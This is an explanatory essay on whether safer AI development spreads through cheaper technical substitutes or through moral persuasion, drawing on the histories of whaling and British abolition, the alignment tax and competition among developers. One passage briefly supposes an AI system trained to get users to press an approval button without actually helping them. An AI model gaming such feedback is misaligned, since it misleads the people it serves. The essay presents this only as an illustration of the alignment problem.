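# Technical substitutes and moral persuasion as drivers of safer AI development

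## What is the difference between replacing a harmful practice and arguing people out of it?

A harmful practice can end because a cheaper or better product arrives and producers drop the old one, without anybody changing their mind about right and wrong. It can also end because campaigners convince people that it is wrong, and those people give it up or pass a law against it. Many cases involve both, and writers disagree about which one ended the practice. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone who wants companies to build safer systems has to decide how much effort to put into making safety cheap and how much into persuading companies to care about it.

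Whaling is the stock example of a harmful practice replaced by a cheaper product. Nineteenth-century households burned whale oil in their lamps until refiners began selling kerosene distilled from petroleum. In *How Capitalism Saved the Whales*, Robbins (1992) makes the strongest version of the popular claim: American whaling declined because of technology, and public conscience and legislation played no part. Robbins ends by crediting Rockefeller, Edison and the inventor of kerosene with saving more whales than Greenpeace ever will.

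There is a milder version. The philosopher Robison-Greene (2019), in *A Question of Motivation*, takes the whaling story from Paul Shapiro's book *Clean Meat* and adds a second step: once people had a viable alternative, they became willing to listen to the ethical arguments. This is a different claim from Robbins's. For Robbins the arguments were unnecessary. For Robison-Greene they did eventually work, but only after kerosene had made it cheap to agree with them. (The history is less tidy than either version, since whalers killed more than 3 million whales in the twentieth century, by the count in Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren't sufficient to solve environmental problems*.)

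Some people now reason about AI in the same way. The essay *Building technology to drive AI governance*, whose author works at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, uses cheap wind and solar power as its model. Economic incentives discouraged cutting emissions until clean energy became cheap, and then they encouraged it. The author wants something similar for the oversight of AI, and warns that safety work inside a company otherwise remains vulnerable to commercial pressure. This leaves open whether safety spreads mainly by becoming cheap enough to win in competition or by changing what developers are willing to do.

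### The basic terms

A *technical substitute* is a product or method that does the same job as a harmful one with less harm or none. Kerosene was a technical substitute for whale oil in lamps but not for whale meat, so whether something counts as a substitute depends on the job.

*Moral persuasion* means changing what people do by changing what they think is right, rather than by changing prices or penalties. *Law* works through penalties such as fines, lost licences and prison. The two often occur together, because campaigners persuade voters and legislators, who then compel everybody else. But a factory owner can obey a law without agreeing with it, and such an owner has not been persuaded.

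The *cost gap* is how much worse the safer option is than the harmful one in price, quality or time. A lamp fuel that sells at the same price as whale oil but fills the room with smoke still has a cost gap. If the safer option is better value overall, the gap is negative.

For AI, much of the discussion concerns *alignment*. Paul Christiano, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, described it in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, as the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what we want them to do. This is difficult because developers can most easily train a system towards things they can count, such as profits, website visits, or users pressing a button to say that the AI did well. A system that is very good at getting people to press the button may not be helping them. Alignment is also separate from competence, so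 an aligned system can still make mistakes, as a well-meaning assistant can. Christiano uses "safety" more broadly, for everything that might go badly with AI and the technical and political work that could help.

### Paying the safety tax or reducing it

In a 2019 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, Christiano said there may be a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and an AI that is competent. He called the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" the "alignment tax", according to the quotation in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Many people say "safety tax" instead. The term is useful in a broad sense, meaning whatever a developer gives up in money, performance or time to make a system safe, which is the same thing as the cost gap.

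Christiano's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019) places alignment within the larger task of making AI go well. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Alignment tax*, describes two approaches that Christiano distinguishes. One is to find ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to pay it or helping groups of them coordinate to pay it together. The other is to reduce the tax through research. Researchers can make the kinds of AI that companies already build easier to align, or they can improve the performance of designs that are easier to align from the start until they are competitive.

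Persuasion and coordination both aim to get developers to accept the sacrifices that a safer practice requires. Persuasion is needed when a developer doesn't think those sacrifices are worthwhile, and coordination when developers would all gladly make them if they could be sure their rivals would too. A law or an enforceable agreement can help the willing developers even if it changes nobody's values.

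The case for reducing the alignment tax is that a high tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wanted a training method with no alignment tax for this reason. Kornai and colleagues (2023) went further and described a "safety dividend" from their own proposal. This would be a negative tax, so a developer would not need moral reasons to choose the safer system.

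Christiano told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that how people behave (how much they invest, whether they can reach agreements, how far they will change course) accounts for more of the variation in outcomes than technical research done in advance. But Christiano also thought behaviour was harder to shift. Raising the amount of research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", while a comparable change in behaviour would be "a kind of epic project". This was one researcher's judgement, made when, by Christiano's account, a big machine-learning conference might have a few papers aimed squarely at alignment. The comparison may not hold for a larger field, where a 10% increase would require much more additional research.

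Research can also make people more willing to accept the drawbacks of safer methods. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano observed that people do not want to build unaligned AI, and that a clearer case that a method will fail lets more of them act on it. An experiment that shows a training method going wrong may change what a developer is prepared to do, even though it does not make safer methods any easier to use.

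### When does a producer switch?

A simple accounting rule, the *adoption condition*, puts substitutes, law and persuasion on one scale. A producer switches to the safer option when

k ≤ b + p + w

Here k is the cost gap, b is what the producer earns from extra sales because customers prefer the safer product, p is the penalties it can expect to avoid, and w is what it will forgo on principle. Robison-Greene uses John Stuart Mill's phrase "internal sanction" for doing something purely because one recognizes that it is good, and w expresses that sanction as an amount of money.

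Suppose the safer version of a product costs 10 more per unit to make. Safety-minded customers bring in an extra 3, the producer avoids expected penalties of 2, and its owners will give up 1 because they think it right. Then k = 10 and the right-hand side is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is 4 too low, so the producer does not switch.

An engineer could close the gap by finding a cheaper way to make the safer version, so that k falls from 10 to 6. A legislature could close it by raising p, the expected penalty, from 2 to 6. If the fine is 40 and the chance of being caught is 5%, p is 2. Inspectors could bring p to 6 by raising the chance to 15%, or legislators could do it by raising the fine to 120. A campaigner could close the gap by persuading the owners to forgo 5 instead of 1. In each case the two sides balance and the producer switches.

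Persuasion can work through customers or voters too. If campaigners win over customers, b rises, and a rise from 3 to 7 would also be enough. If they win over voters, p rises. Only winning over the producers themselves raises w. A movement can therefore change many people's minds without changing the producers' own moral views.

Measurement matters for similar reasons. Customers need to see that a product is safer before they can pay extra for it, and inspectors have to detect harm to punish it. *Building technology to drive AI governance* notes that AI lacks good public measures of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It expresses the hope that such measures would work as standard fuel-efficiency ratings did for cars, which made efficiency a selling point. In the adoption condition, a trustworthy rating raises b and makes p easier to enforce, but does not change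 k.

The terms can also combine, which makes it hard to assign credit. If we start again from the shortfall of 4, and engineers bring k down to 8 while campaigners bring w up to 3, then 8 ≤ 3 + 2 + 3 and the producer switches. Without the engineers, k would be 10 against 8, and without the campaigners it would be 8 against 6, so the switch needed both. The question of which one "really" caused it has no answer. In Robison-Greene's version of the whaling story, the causes combine in this way.

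### Why competition limits sacrifice

The value of w depends on both how much the owners care and how much they can afford. Suppose the producer in the example makes a profit of 4 per unit on the harmful version. Switching costs 10 and brings back 3 in sales and 2 in avoided penalties, so the producer is 5 worse off on every unit, and its profit of 4 becomes a loss of 1. The owners may be sincere about forgoing 5, but they cannot keep doing it, because either they will run out of money or a rival still selling the harmful version will undercut them and take their customers. A firm that made 20 per unit could give up the same 5 and still make 15.

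Competition tends to reduce profit margins, which lowers the largest w that a firm can sustain. Coordination raises this limit, because if every firm takes on the extra cost at once, they can all raise their prices with much less fear of losing customers to each other.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem with AI, because developers cannot go slowly when others are not. He then qualified this considerably, saying that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without competition, which would mean that competition causes most of it and impatience the rest.

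Economists disagree about whether competition generally weakens ethics. In the working-paper version of *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) model a firm whose customers can see how much costly moral action it chooses to take. The firm gains from following its own conscience and from the higher prices that ethically minded customers will pay, and the amount of moral action it chooses does not depend on how intense competition is. This result goes against the usual worry, which they state as "If I don't do it, someone else will". The published version (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2024) adds the important qualification that intense competition leaves the standards of profitable suppliers unchanged but may lower those of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. The firm that wants to forgo 5 on a margin of 4 looks like one of these highly ethical suppliers.

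Ponthière and Stevens, in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, reject the result. They argue that markets crowd out moral values, in part because markets transmit those values imperfectly and so produce too little moral action. The argument that competition is harmless to ethics is strongest when buyers can tell a careful firm from a careless one, and buyers of AI currently have few good public measures for doing so. The safer conclusion is that competition need not make firms worse, but it limits how much an unusually scrupulous firm can give up by itself.

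### How to judge a historical case

The adoption condition also suggests checking the order of events in the historical record first, because a substitute that arrived after a practice had collapsed cannot have caused the collapse. But a substitute that appears shortly before a ban may still be a result of it, because producers can see a ban coming and start work on a substitute before it takes effect.

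The size of the cost gap when producers switched also helps explain why they did. If the safer option was already cheaper and just as good, self-interest is enough to explain the change. If it was still much more expensive, producers must have had another reason to bear the difference, and the historian should look for penalties, customer pressure or moral principles. A cheap alternative that sat unused for decades is harder for advocates of substitutes to explain. It suggests either that the cost gap was larger than it looked or that the people making the decision would not have gained from switching.

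That is why it matters who paid. A cost gap can fall on producers, customers, workers or taxpayers. A taxpayer-funded subsidy lowers k for the producer, just as a technical advance would. But the public may have needed a lot of persuading before it voted to spend its own money on ending a harm.

The last test, which is the most important and the least certain, is to estimate what would probably have happened without the campaign and what would probably have happened without the substitute. It can help to compare a country that had the new technology but no campaign with one that had the campaign but not the technology. It also helps to measure *displacement*, the amount of the harmful practice that disappears for each unit of the substitute added. If displacement is 1, each new unit replaces a harmful one. If it is 0.1, nine-tenths of the new units are used in addition to the harmful ones.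 Sometimes a technology that people expected to reduce a harmful activity increases it, an effect called *rebound*. Sales of the substitute can rise sharply in all three cases, so sales figures alone don't show how much harm it prevented.

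## Did kerosene save the whales?

Kerosene helped end American whaling, but most of the whales killed by commercial whalers worldwide died later, when kerosene was already cheap. *Natural Resources*, a chapter of Davis, Gallman and Gleiter's (1997) economic history of the American whaling fleet, estimates that whalers of all nations killed about 236,000 sperm whales and 180,000 baleen whales (filter feeders such as right whales and bowheads) in the nineteenth century. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) counts nearly 2.9 million large whales killed in the twentieth century, about seven times as many.

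### How whale oil lost the lamp

Nineteenth-century whalers sold two kinds of oil. Sperm oil burned brightly, and public authorities bought it for street lamps and lighthouses. Oil from baleen whales, which the trade called whale oil, was cheaper and dimmer, and it smelled. Ordinary households used it for lighting. Mills and railways used both oils as lubricants. *Product Markets* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) traces these sales, and petroleum appears surprisingly late in its account.

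Lard oil competed with whale oil from the beginning, but poorly, because it congealed in the lamp. In the late 1830s, soap makers in Cincinnati found that heating lard with alkali produced an oil that flowed properly, and in 1862 American lighthouses switched from sperm oil to lard oil. Another substitute, camphene (redistilled turpentine), gave a bright light without any smell. It sold in large quantities even though it sometimes exploded.

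Coal gas was a bigger threat to whale oil. In 1846 the United States cut its duty on British gas-making coal from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton, and gas companies switched to coal and lowered their prices. American gas output was worth about a quarter as much as the country's refined whale and fish oil in 1850, and twice as much by 1860. During the same decade, refiners trying to produce a lubricant learned to turn coal into kerosene, which became the leading lamp fuel.

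Whale products made up 69% of the value of lighting and lubricating products sold in the United States in 1850, and 18% in 1860. Most of that fall came before anybody could buy much petroleum, since Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859. The whaling fleet was still almost as large in 1860 as it had ever been, because the market for lighting and lubricating products had grown so fast.

Petroleum then made recovery impossible. In Philadelphia in the 1870s, a gallon of whale oil cost about four times as much as a gallon of refined petroleum, and sperm oil cost more than eight times as much. At those prices, households had a reason to switch even if they had no moral objection to whaling. American output of whale oil fell from 8.3 million gallons a year in the late 1840s to less than 1 million in the late 1870s.

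Governments also contributed to this, though not to protect whales. Besides the tariff cut, there was a wartime federal tax of $2 a gallon on alcohol. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the tax also applied to camphene and left kerosene as the obvious choice for consumers.

### Did the whalers run out of whales?

On a rival account, substitutes hardly mattered because whalers were already running short of whales. The economist Gernot Wagner points out in *Whale blubber and horse manure* that whale oil production began to fall about a decade before the fleet reached its greatest size, as crews weren't finding enough whales. Penn State's course material *Running Out of Whales* draws on work that treats American whaling as a Hubbert cycle, in which output rises and then falls as producers use up a limited resource.

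Davis and colleagues test this by comparing the number of whales killed with the original population. They estimate this at 1.8 to 2.4 million sperm whales, so the century's hunting killed between 8% and 18% of them, depending on the assumed average oil yield per whale. These population estimates are uncertain because biologists infer them partly from how much food the oceans could supply. But even if the true number was half the lower estimate, whalers killed only about a quarter of the population over almost a hundred years, while the whales kept breeding. Heavy hunting should also leave younger, smaller whales that yield less oil, but the average yield per sperm whale shows no trend from the 1820s to the 1920s.

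Baleen whales fared worse. Whalers killed a number equal to almost half of the initial population of at least 367,000, and bowheads in the western Arctic and gray whales off California suffered badly. Still, Davis and colleagues calculate that the baleen stock could have supported a catch of about 11,000 a year, and American whalers never took as many as 7,000. They admit that treating several species as one population is only good enough for illustration. On their reading, the fleet began to shrink before whales became seriously scarce.

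Prices complicate the picture and partly support Wagner's argument. The figures below for American sperm oil are five-year averages from tables that Davis and colleagues compiled, with prices adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Output (million gallons a year) | Price (dollars a barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1840s | 4.97 | 31.42 |
| Early 1850s | 2.84 | 45.45 |
| Late 1860s | 1.31 | 39.33 |
| Late 1870s | 1.31 | 33.25 |
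| Late 1880s | 0.64 | 25.25 |

Between the early 1840s and the early 1850s, output fell by 43% and the price rose by 45%. The price normally falls when customers leave for a better product, so it looks more as if demand was growing, much of it from cotton mills, while the fleet could no longer supply oil at the old cost. Davis and colleagues blame rising costs mainly on the labour market, and they also suspect that whales had learned to avoid boats. Whatever the cause, the high price of whale oil gave inventors a reason to work on lard, turpentine and coal. After the 1860s, price and output both declined, as one would expect if customers were switching to petroleum.

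So the shortage, such as it was, probably helped to bring the substitutes in, and the substitutes then finished the trade.

### The second hunt

American whalers had mostly left the rorquals alone. These baleen whales, which include the blue, the fin and the sei, swam so fast that men in rowing boats could rarely get near them. *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes a Scottish crew who put three harpoons into a blue whale and attached their lines to a 340-ton steamer. The whale towed the ship and three boats for fourteen hours before the lines broke.

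The Norwegian Svend Foyn solved the problem in the 1860s by fitting a small, fast steamship with a bow cannon that fired explosive harpoons. A steam winch kept the dead whale from sinking. Petroleum was driving down the price of whale oil, and rorqual oil was of poor quality. But Norwegian labour was cheap and the whales were plentiful close to shore, so Foyn and his imitators could make money at prices that were ruining American whalers.

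Early in the twentieth century, chemists gave whalers a much better market. Hydrogenation, which turns liquid oils into solid fats, made whale oil white and removed its fishy taste, and manufacturers began to put it into soap and margarine. The first factory ship with a stern slipway followed in 1925, allowing the crew to haul a whole whale aboard and process it at sea. The Antarctic catch was 10,488 whales that year, 40,201 in 1931, and 46,039 in the 1937–38 season, the largest in the history of whaling.

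Demand for sperm whales also returned, mainly for specialised lubricants. Whalers took more than 8,000 of them in 1950, over three times as many as in 1850, according to *Why Oil Didn’t Save the Whales* (Resilience, 2020), by the social scientist and farmer Chris Smaje. One reason was that few blue whales were left to catch. The US agency NOAA Fisheries (2014) puts the twentieth-century catch at more than 760,000 sperm whales, over three times the nineteenth-century total.

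### York's argument

The sociologist Richard York used these numbers to make his argument in a 2017 essay, *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, which a second article on Resilience quotes at length. His evidence is mainly when the whales were killed. Sailing crews killed an estimated 300,000 sperm whales between 1712 and 1899. Industrial whalers matched that figure between 1900 and mid-1962, and again in the next ten years.

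York argues that petroleum failed to protect whales for two reasons. First, fossil fuels made hunters far more powerful. "The factory ship and its fleet could not exist without fossil fuels", York writes, because fuel drove the ships, ran the freezers for the meat and powered the processing of the oil before it went rancid. Second, companies with more whale oil to sell looked for more uses for it. In the mid-1930s, whale oil made up 37% of British margarine. York thinks businesses generally adopt a technology to increase profits, and that conservation is at best a side effect. York concludes that protecting whales required bans or restrictions on whaling, and expects that fossil fuels will require them too, since renewable energy may supplement fossil fuels without replacing them.

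The American market of the 1850s gives a rough example of displacement, the harm removed per unit of the substitute. According to Davis and colleagues, annual domestic sales of whale products fell by $3.4 million between 1850 and 1860, while sales of gas, mineral oils and other animal oils rose by $17.4 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a displacement of about 0.2 by value, which means that about four-fifths of the added sales met new demand.

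That calculation assumes that whaling would otherwise have stayed the same size. The proper comparison is with what would have happened without the substitute, which nobody observed. The American economy grew by 69% in the decade. If sales of whale products had grown as fast, they would have reached $13.4 million in 1860 instead of the actual $4.5 million, and displacement would be about 0.5. Davis and colleagues doubt that the fleet could have expanded enough to meet the country's needs, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates.

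Rebound works in the opposite direction. If d is displacement, S is the amount of the substitute added and R is the rebound, meaning the extra harm that the same technology makes possible, then

change in harm = R − dS

A technology can have a large d and still do damage overall if R is larger. (Whether cheaper safety would cause a rebound in the use of AI is a live question for the same reason.)

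York argues that R was enormous for whales. I think this is true of fossil fuels as a group but less clear for kerosene.

Foyn's steamships ran on coal, and the invention of the harpoon cannon didn't depend on a new lamp fuel. Cheap petroleum also held down the price of whale oil for decades. If Drake had found no oil, whalers with coal-fired ships could still have gone to the Antarctic, perhaps in greater numbers, because whale oil would have fetched more. Kerosene may have spared whales throughout, but engine-powered ships and demand for margarine led to far more whale deaths than it prevented.

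### Did fossil fuels save the whales a second time?

Messinger and Trembath (2025), in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, respond to the journalist Ed Conway, who had credited whaling bans with saving the whales and cited York among others. They concede that petroleum led to industrial whaling, but argue that oil companies then saved the whales a second time by developing chemical replacements for sperm oil. They also argue that governments banned whaling only once it was easy to do without.

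Their main evidence comes from a 1971 meeting of the American lubricating-grease industry. P. F. Thompson, a twenty-year veteran of the additives trade, reported replacements that matched sperm oil in performance for the price, and said factories were already using most of them. J. M. Calkins of Calber Chemical thought the replacements were as good or better. A more cautious view at the meeting was that relatively few would match all of sperm oil's qualities. Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972, and the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, agreed in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling.

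They date Drake's strike to 1858 instead of 1859, which doesn't affect the argument. They also link the fall in the American catch to the coal tariff cut of 1846, but this fits badly with the price of sperm oil, which was still rising in the early 1850s.

A more serious difficulty is that regulation began before the 1971 meeting. The commission gave blue whales complete protection in 1965 and set quotas for each species in 1970. Congress had passed an earlier Endangered Species Conservation Act in 1969. Lubricant makers testing replacements therefore had some reason to expect trouble over sperm oil, and the expectation of a ban may have encouraged the substitute. Messinger and Trembath themselves describe a Gulf Oil chemist's 1939 patents on artificial sperm oils. In 1972 a Chevron researcher reviewed those patents and wrote that replacement depended "more on economic factors than synthetic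 difficulties". If the chemistry had been feasible for three decades, something else must explain why companies adopted it when they did.

The replacements also cannot explain the end of the larger hunt. Messinger and Trembath include margarine among the products made from sperm oil, but Davis and colleagues note that sperm oil is a wax and that manufacturers could not hydrogenate it. They made margarine from the oil of blue whales, fin whales and their relatives. A new additive for engine grease could spare sperm whales, but it gave margarine makers no reason to buy less whale oil.

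### Why the ban came when it did

For roughly its first twenty years, the whaling commission did almost nothing to protect whales. Governments founded it in 1946, and any member could exempt itself from a rule by objecting. When the commission voted in 1954 to protect blue whales in part of the Antarctic, a Dutch objection alone blocked the measure. The commission also set quotas in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales, so crews hunted the most valuable species until it was scarce and then moved to the next.

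Rocha and colleagues estimate that the Soviet Union caught 534,204 whales and left 178,811 of them out of its reports to the commission. According to Resilience, Soviet crews took humpbacks in the 1960s to meet the targets of five-year plans, even though there was little need for the meat or oil. A cheaper substitute has little effect on a producer that isn't trying to profit from the oil.

The world catch peaked in the early 1960s, well before the moratorium. The shortage of whales clearly contributed to this decline, though it explains the earlier American one poorly. According to figures collected by Davis and colleagues, the Southern Hemisphere had about 270,000 blue whales before the industrial hunt and 7,000 to 8,000 in 1978. Fin whales had fallen from 607,000 to 130,000. Whaling shrank partly because whales had become expensive to find, and partly because the commission, persuaded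 by an independent study of the stocks, adopted stricter rules from the mid-1960s.

This changed which countries stood to lose from a ban. In 1978 Japan and the Soviet Union took 80% of the catch of the commission's member countries, so most of the other governments had little or no whaling industry to give up. They could vote for the moratorium whether or not anybody had found a good substitute for sperm oil. The countries that objected or held out in 1982 were Japan, Iceland, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union.

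A low cost doesn't make anybody act, though, and the campaigns of the 1970s probably mattered most at this stage. Greenpeace activists put small boats between the whales and the harpoon guns, and public opposition grew through the decade. In the Resilience essay, Smaje argues that the moratorium would have been less likely without the activists, but thinks it's impossible to say how much they contributed. Substitutes for almost every whale product had existed long before 1982 without stopping the hunt, which is a good argument against giving substitutes all the credit. But it doesn't show that the campaigners could have won while whale oil was still a large part of Europe's margarine.

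Earlier attempts to restrict whaling suggest that they would have struggled. Norway banned whaling off its own coast in 1904, after fishermen and neighbours of the whaling stations protested, and the whalers went to other waters. British officials in the Falkland Islands limited licences, and companies got around the limits by building factory ships that could work on the open sea. When Norway stopped its own fleet for the 1931–32 season, the Antarctic catch fell from 40,201 whales to 9,572, but the market was so glutted that a pause suited many sellers, and whalers set their record catch six years later.

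The restriction was much more effective after 1982. The moratorium took effect in the 1985/86 season, and whalers have caught no blue or right whales since, according to the catch records that Our World in Data (2026) uses. By the beginning of 1992 only Japan and Iceland were still whaling, although Norway started again that July. Substitutes for sperm oil did not meet the demand for whale meat, which is one reason a ban was still needed.

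Messinger and Trembath argue more broadly that governments will regulate, and companies will comply, only when they can reasonably expect a suitable substitute. The order of events is compatible with that claim, but it is much weaker evidence that substitutes caused the ban, because whaling continued for more than a decade after the 1971 meeting and the ban came only after years of depletion and protest. The best-supported reading is that substitutes and the industry's decline made the moratorium affordable, and that campaigners helped to get it adopted.

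Robbins's claim that conscience and legislation played no part is therefore roughly right about American lamps in the 1860s, but wrong about whaling as a whole. A cheaper fuel ended one use of whales, but it did not protect them when people found another use for them and a better way to kill them.

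## Did the British slave trade end because it stopped paying?

Britain banned its slave trade while it was the leading carrier of slaves across the Atlantic, whereas most of the governments that voted to stop commercial whaling had little whaling left to give up. Abolition is therefore the most serious case against the view that economics decides when a harmful practice ends. In 1807 Parliament barred British subjects from the trade and British colonies from importing slaves. In 1833 it passed a law to free nearly 800,000 people in those colonies, and until the 1860s the Royal Navy hunted other countries' slave ships.

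Whether this really was a sacrifice is a question that historians have argued over for eighty years.

### Williams and the decline of sugar

*Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the historian Eric Williams, is the classic statement of the economic explanation for abolition. Earlier British historians had described abolition as a victory for Christian conscience. Williams thought they had ignored economic factors, and he wanted an explanation based on financial factors that could be measured.

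Williams argued that the first British sugar planters grew rich because they had the best soil and because the Navigation Acts, which kept colonial trade in British hands, guaranteed them high prices at home. This protection then led them to grow too much, and sugar output in the British West Indies more than doubled between 1750 and 1775. The American Revolution cut the islands off from their food supplies. The prices of flour and salted meat doubled, and 15,000 enslaved people in Jamaica died of famine between 1780 and 1787. Williams saw this as the start of a permanent decline. In his view, Britain was turning to factories and free trade and had no reason to keep paying extra for colonial sugar, so "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", just as overproduction in 1833 led to emancipation. He admired the abolitionists as propagandists but did not think they had decided the matter.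 If he was right, the cost gap in the adoption condition had closed before abolition, and nobody had to give up much on principle.

The idea spread well beyond universities. In The New York Review of Books in the 1980s, the historian David Brion Davis reported finding it in Air Jamaica's in-flight magazine, which explained the end of slavery in one sentence about the decline of sugar.

### Drescher's figures, and a reply

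Seymour Drescher attacked the argument in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. Williams had relied heavily on British overseas trade statistics, and Drescher used the same kind to show that the West Indies were becoming more valuable. Their share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, as Parliament was acting against the slave trade. British ships carried a rising share of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves, 52% between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced a rising share of the world's sugar, 55% in 1805–06.

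The colonies also had room to expand. Drescher's later essay, *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, describes a warning that the politician George Canning gave the House of Commons in 1802. Trinidad, which Britain had recently captured, had almost as much unplanted land fit for sugar as Jamaica, but only 10,000 slaves compared with Jamaica's quarter of a million. Jamaican planters had imported nearly 700,000 Africans over a century to reach that number. William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, feared that Trinidad would take a million more. Planters also fought to keep the trade, which suggests they still had a use for it. Wilberforce told constituents in 1807 that most established planters sincerely believed abolition would reduce their gains.

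Gresham College's *Slavery and the British Economy* places the peak of British slave trading in 1751–75, when British ships carried 832,047 people, or 43% of the total. This looks less favourable to Drescher, but the lower total for the next 25 years is compatible with a strong recovery in the 1790s, because that period includes the American war, when slave captains sailed from island to island struggling to sell their captives.

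The best reply to Drescher is David Beck Ryden's 2001 paper *Does Decline Make Sense?*, which is about sugar prices. Both sides had used the London price, which included the cost of getting the sugar there in wartime. Ryden instead collected prices from the accounts of Jamaican estates, mostly in one western parish, and adjusted them for inflation. The price planters received fell by 10.5 shillings a hundredweight between 1795 and 1807, a drop of more than 40%. Ryden accepts that trade with the islands was at its peak in 1807, but argues that planters were selling more and more sugar into a glutted market. The Navigation Acts could no longer help them, because the surplus had to compete abroad with foreign sugar.

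This evidence shows that planters were in trouble, though the fall in prices is measured from an unusual high, after the revolution in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) ruined the richest sugar colony in the Americas and briefly pushed prices up. The planters' losses also don't show that Britain gained by abolition. A glut might have given established planters a reason to want fewer slaves in Trinidad, but they opposed the ban, and foreign planters could keep buying Africans and expanding. Low prices may have made the planters easier to defeat politically. They had only about twenty to thirty-six committed supporters in the Commons between 1796 and 1807.

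### What abolition cost Britain

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimated that giving up the slave trade and slavery cost Britain an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They compared what happened with what Britain would have earned and spent if it had kept trading in slaves and using them.

| Source of loss | Share of national income a year (%) |
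|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Business of shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

These lines add up to 1.95%, but the published total matches the sum without exports to West Africa, perhaps because those exports overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders.

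Compensation is the easiest cost to check. In 1833 Parliament set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Britain's national debt was then about £800 million, or 225% of annual national product, which puts national product at about £356 million. The compensation was therefore 5.6% of one year's product, or 0.09% a year if spread over sixty years. Officials expected that paying it off would require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years.

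The largest items in the estimate are much less certain, because they measure business that British firms never did. Shipowners and sailors who left the slave trade could find other work, so the country lost only the difference in earnings. Compensation and suppression alone cost 0.14% of national product a year, less than the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Higher sugar prices and lost customs revenue bring the cost to 0.46%. The full estimate is nearly eight times the aid figure. The size of the loss is therefore open to argument, but Britain lost money by every one of these measures. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease on the West African coast.

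The compensation also bears on the dispute between Williams and Drescher, because officials based the rates on slave prices between 1823 and 1830. Drescher puts the average payment for a working slave at £58.50 in British Guiana and £22.90 in Jamaica, and the payments covered only part of the market value. Buyers in those years were evidently still willing to pay a lot for slaves, especially where there was new land to plant.

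Kaufmann and Pape think the British were aware of these costs. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while saying they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended. Opponents of the campaign against the trade publicised its costs at every stage, and in 1850 Parliament voted down a motion to withdraw the African squadron. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the patrols, which found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. The post's author, who usually teaches students to look for self-interest in politics, accepts this as a case of principle.

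### Why the movement began in the 1780s

Moral principle alone can't explain when the British slave trade ended. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century, but for decades they did almost nothing about it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote about this gap between belief and action in his book *Moral Capital*. In an interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says people rarely mobilise around what they think is ethical, and more often find ways to justify what makes them uncomfortable.

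In Brown's account, the quarrel with America made slavery a political subject. Everybody in the empire except the enslaved had benefited from keeping quiet about it. In the 1770s American patriots began to blame British merchants for the trade, and the British blamed American planters for buying the slaves. Neither side did much to stop the trade at first, but both had now admitted that it deserved blame. Brown argues that the Revolution created the conditions for an antislavery movement, not that it caused one.

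Quakers supplied much of the organisation. They had owned slaves from their first arrival in the Americas until purists among them made giving up slaves a test of being a proper Quaker. They had no rigid hierarchy that could silence these purists. The political climate of the American Revolution then encouraged Quakers to take the cause to everybody else. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement throughout, joined at 23 or 24 and hoped to make his name through it. Brown thinks almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them, but that this did not make them insincere.

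Religion gave many supporters of abolition a reason to accept the expense. According to Kaufmann and Pape, Protestants outside the Church of England formed the core of the movement, and they believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. Many people saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as such a punishment. The price of sugar mattered little to people who feared that slavery might bring ruin on England.

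The campaigners founded their London committee in 1787. In 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men, few of whom could vote. A bill passed the Commons in 1792 but stalled in the Lords, and war with revolutionary France then made all reform look dangerous. When Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, only about thirty members of the Commons were committed to abolition on religious grounds. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the aristocrats who ran Parliament passed it because they wanted to look responsive to the public, and this was a safer concession than giving more people the vote.

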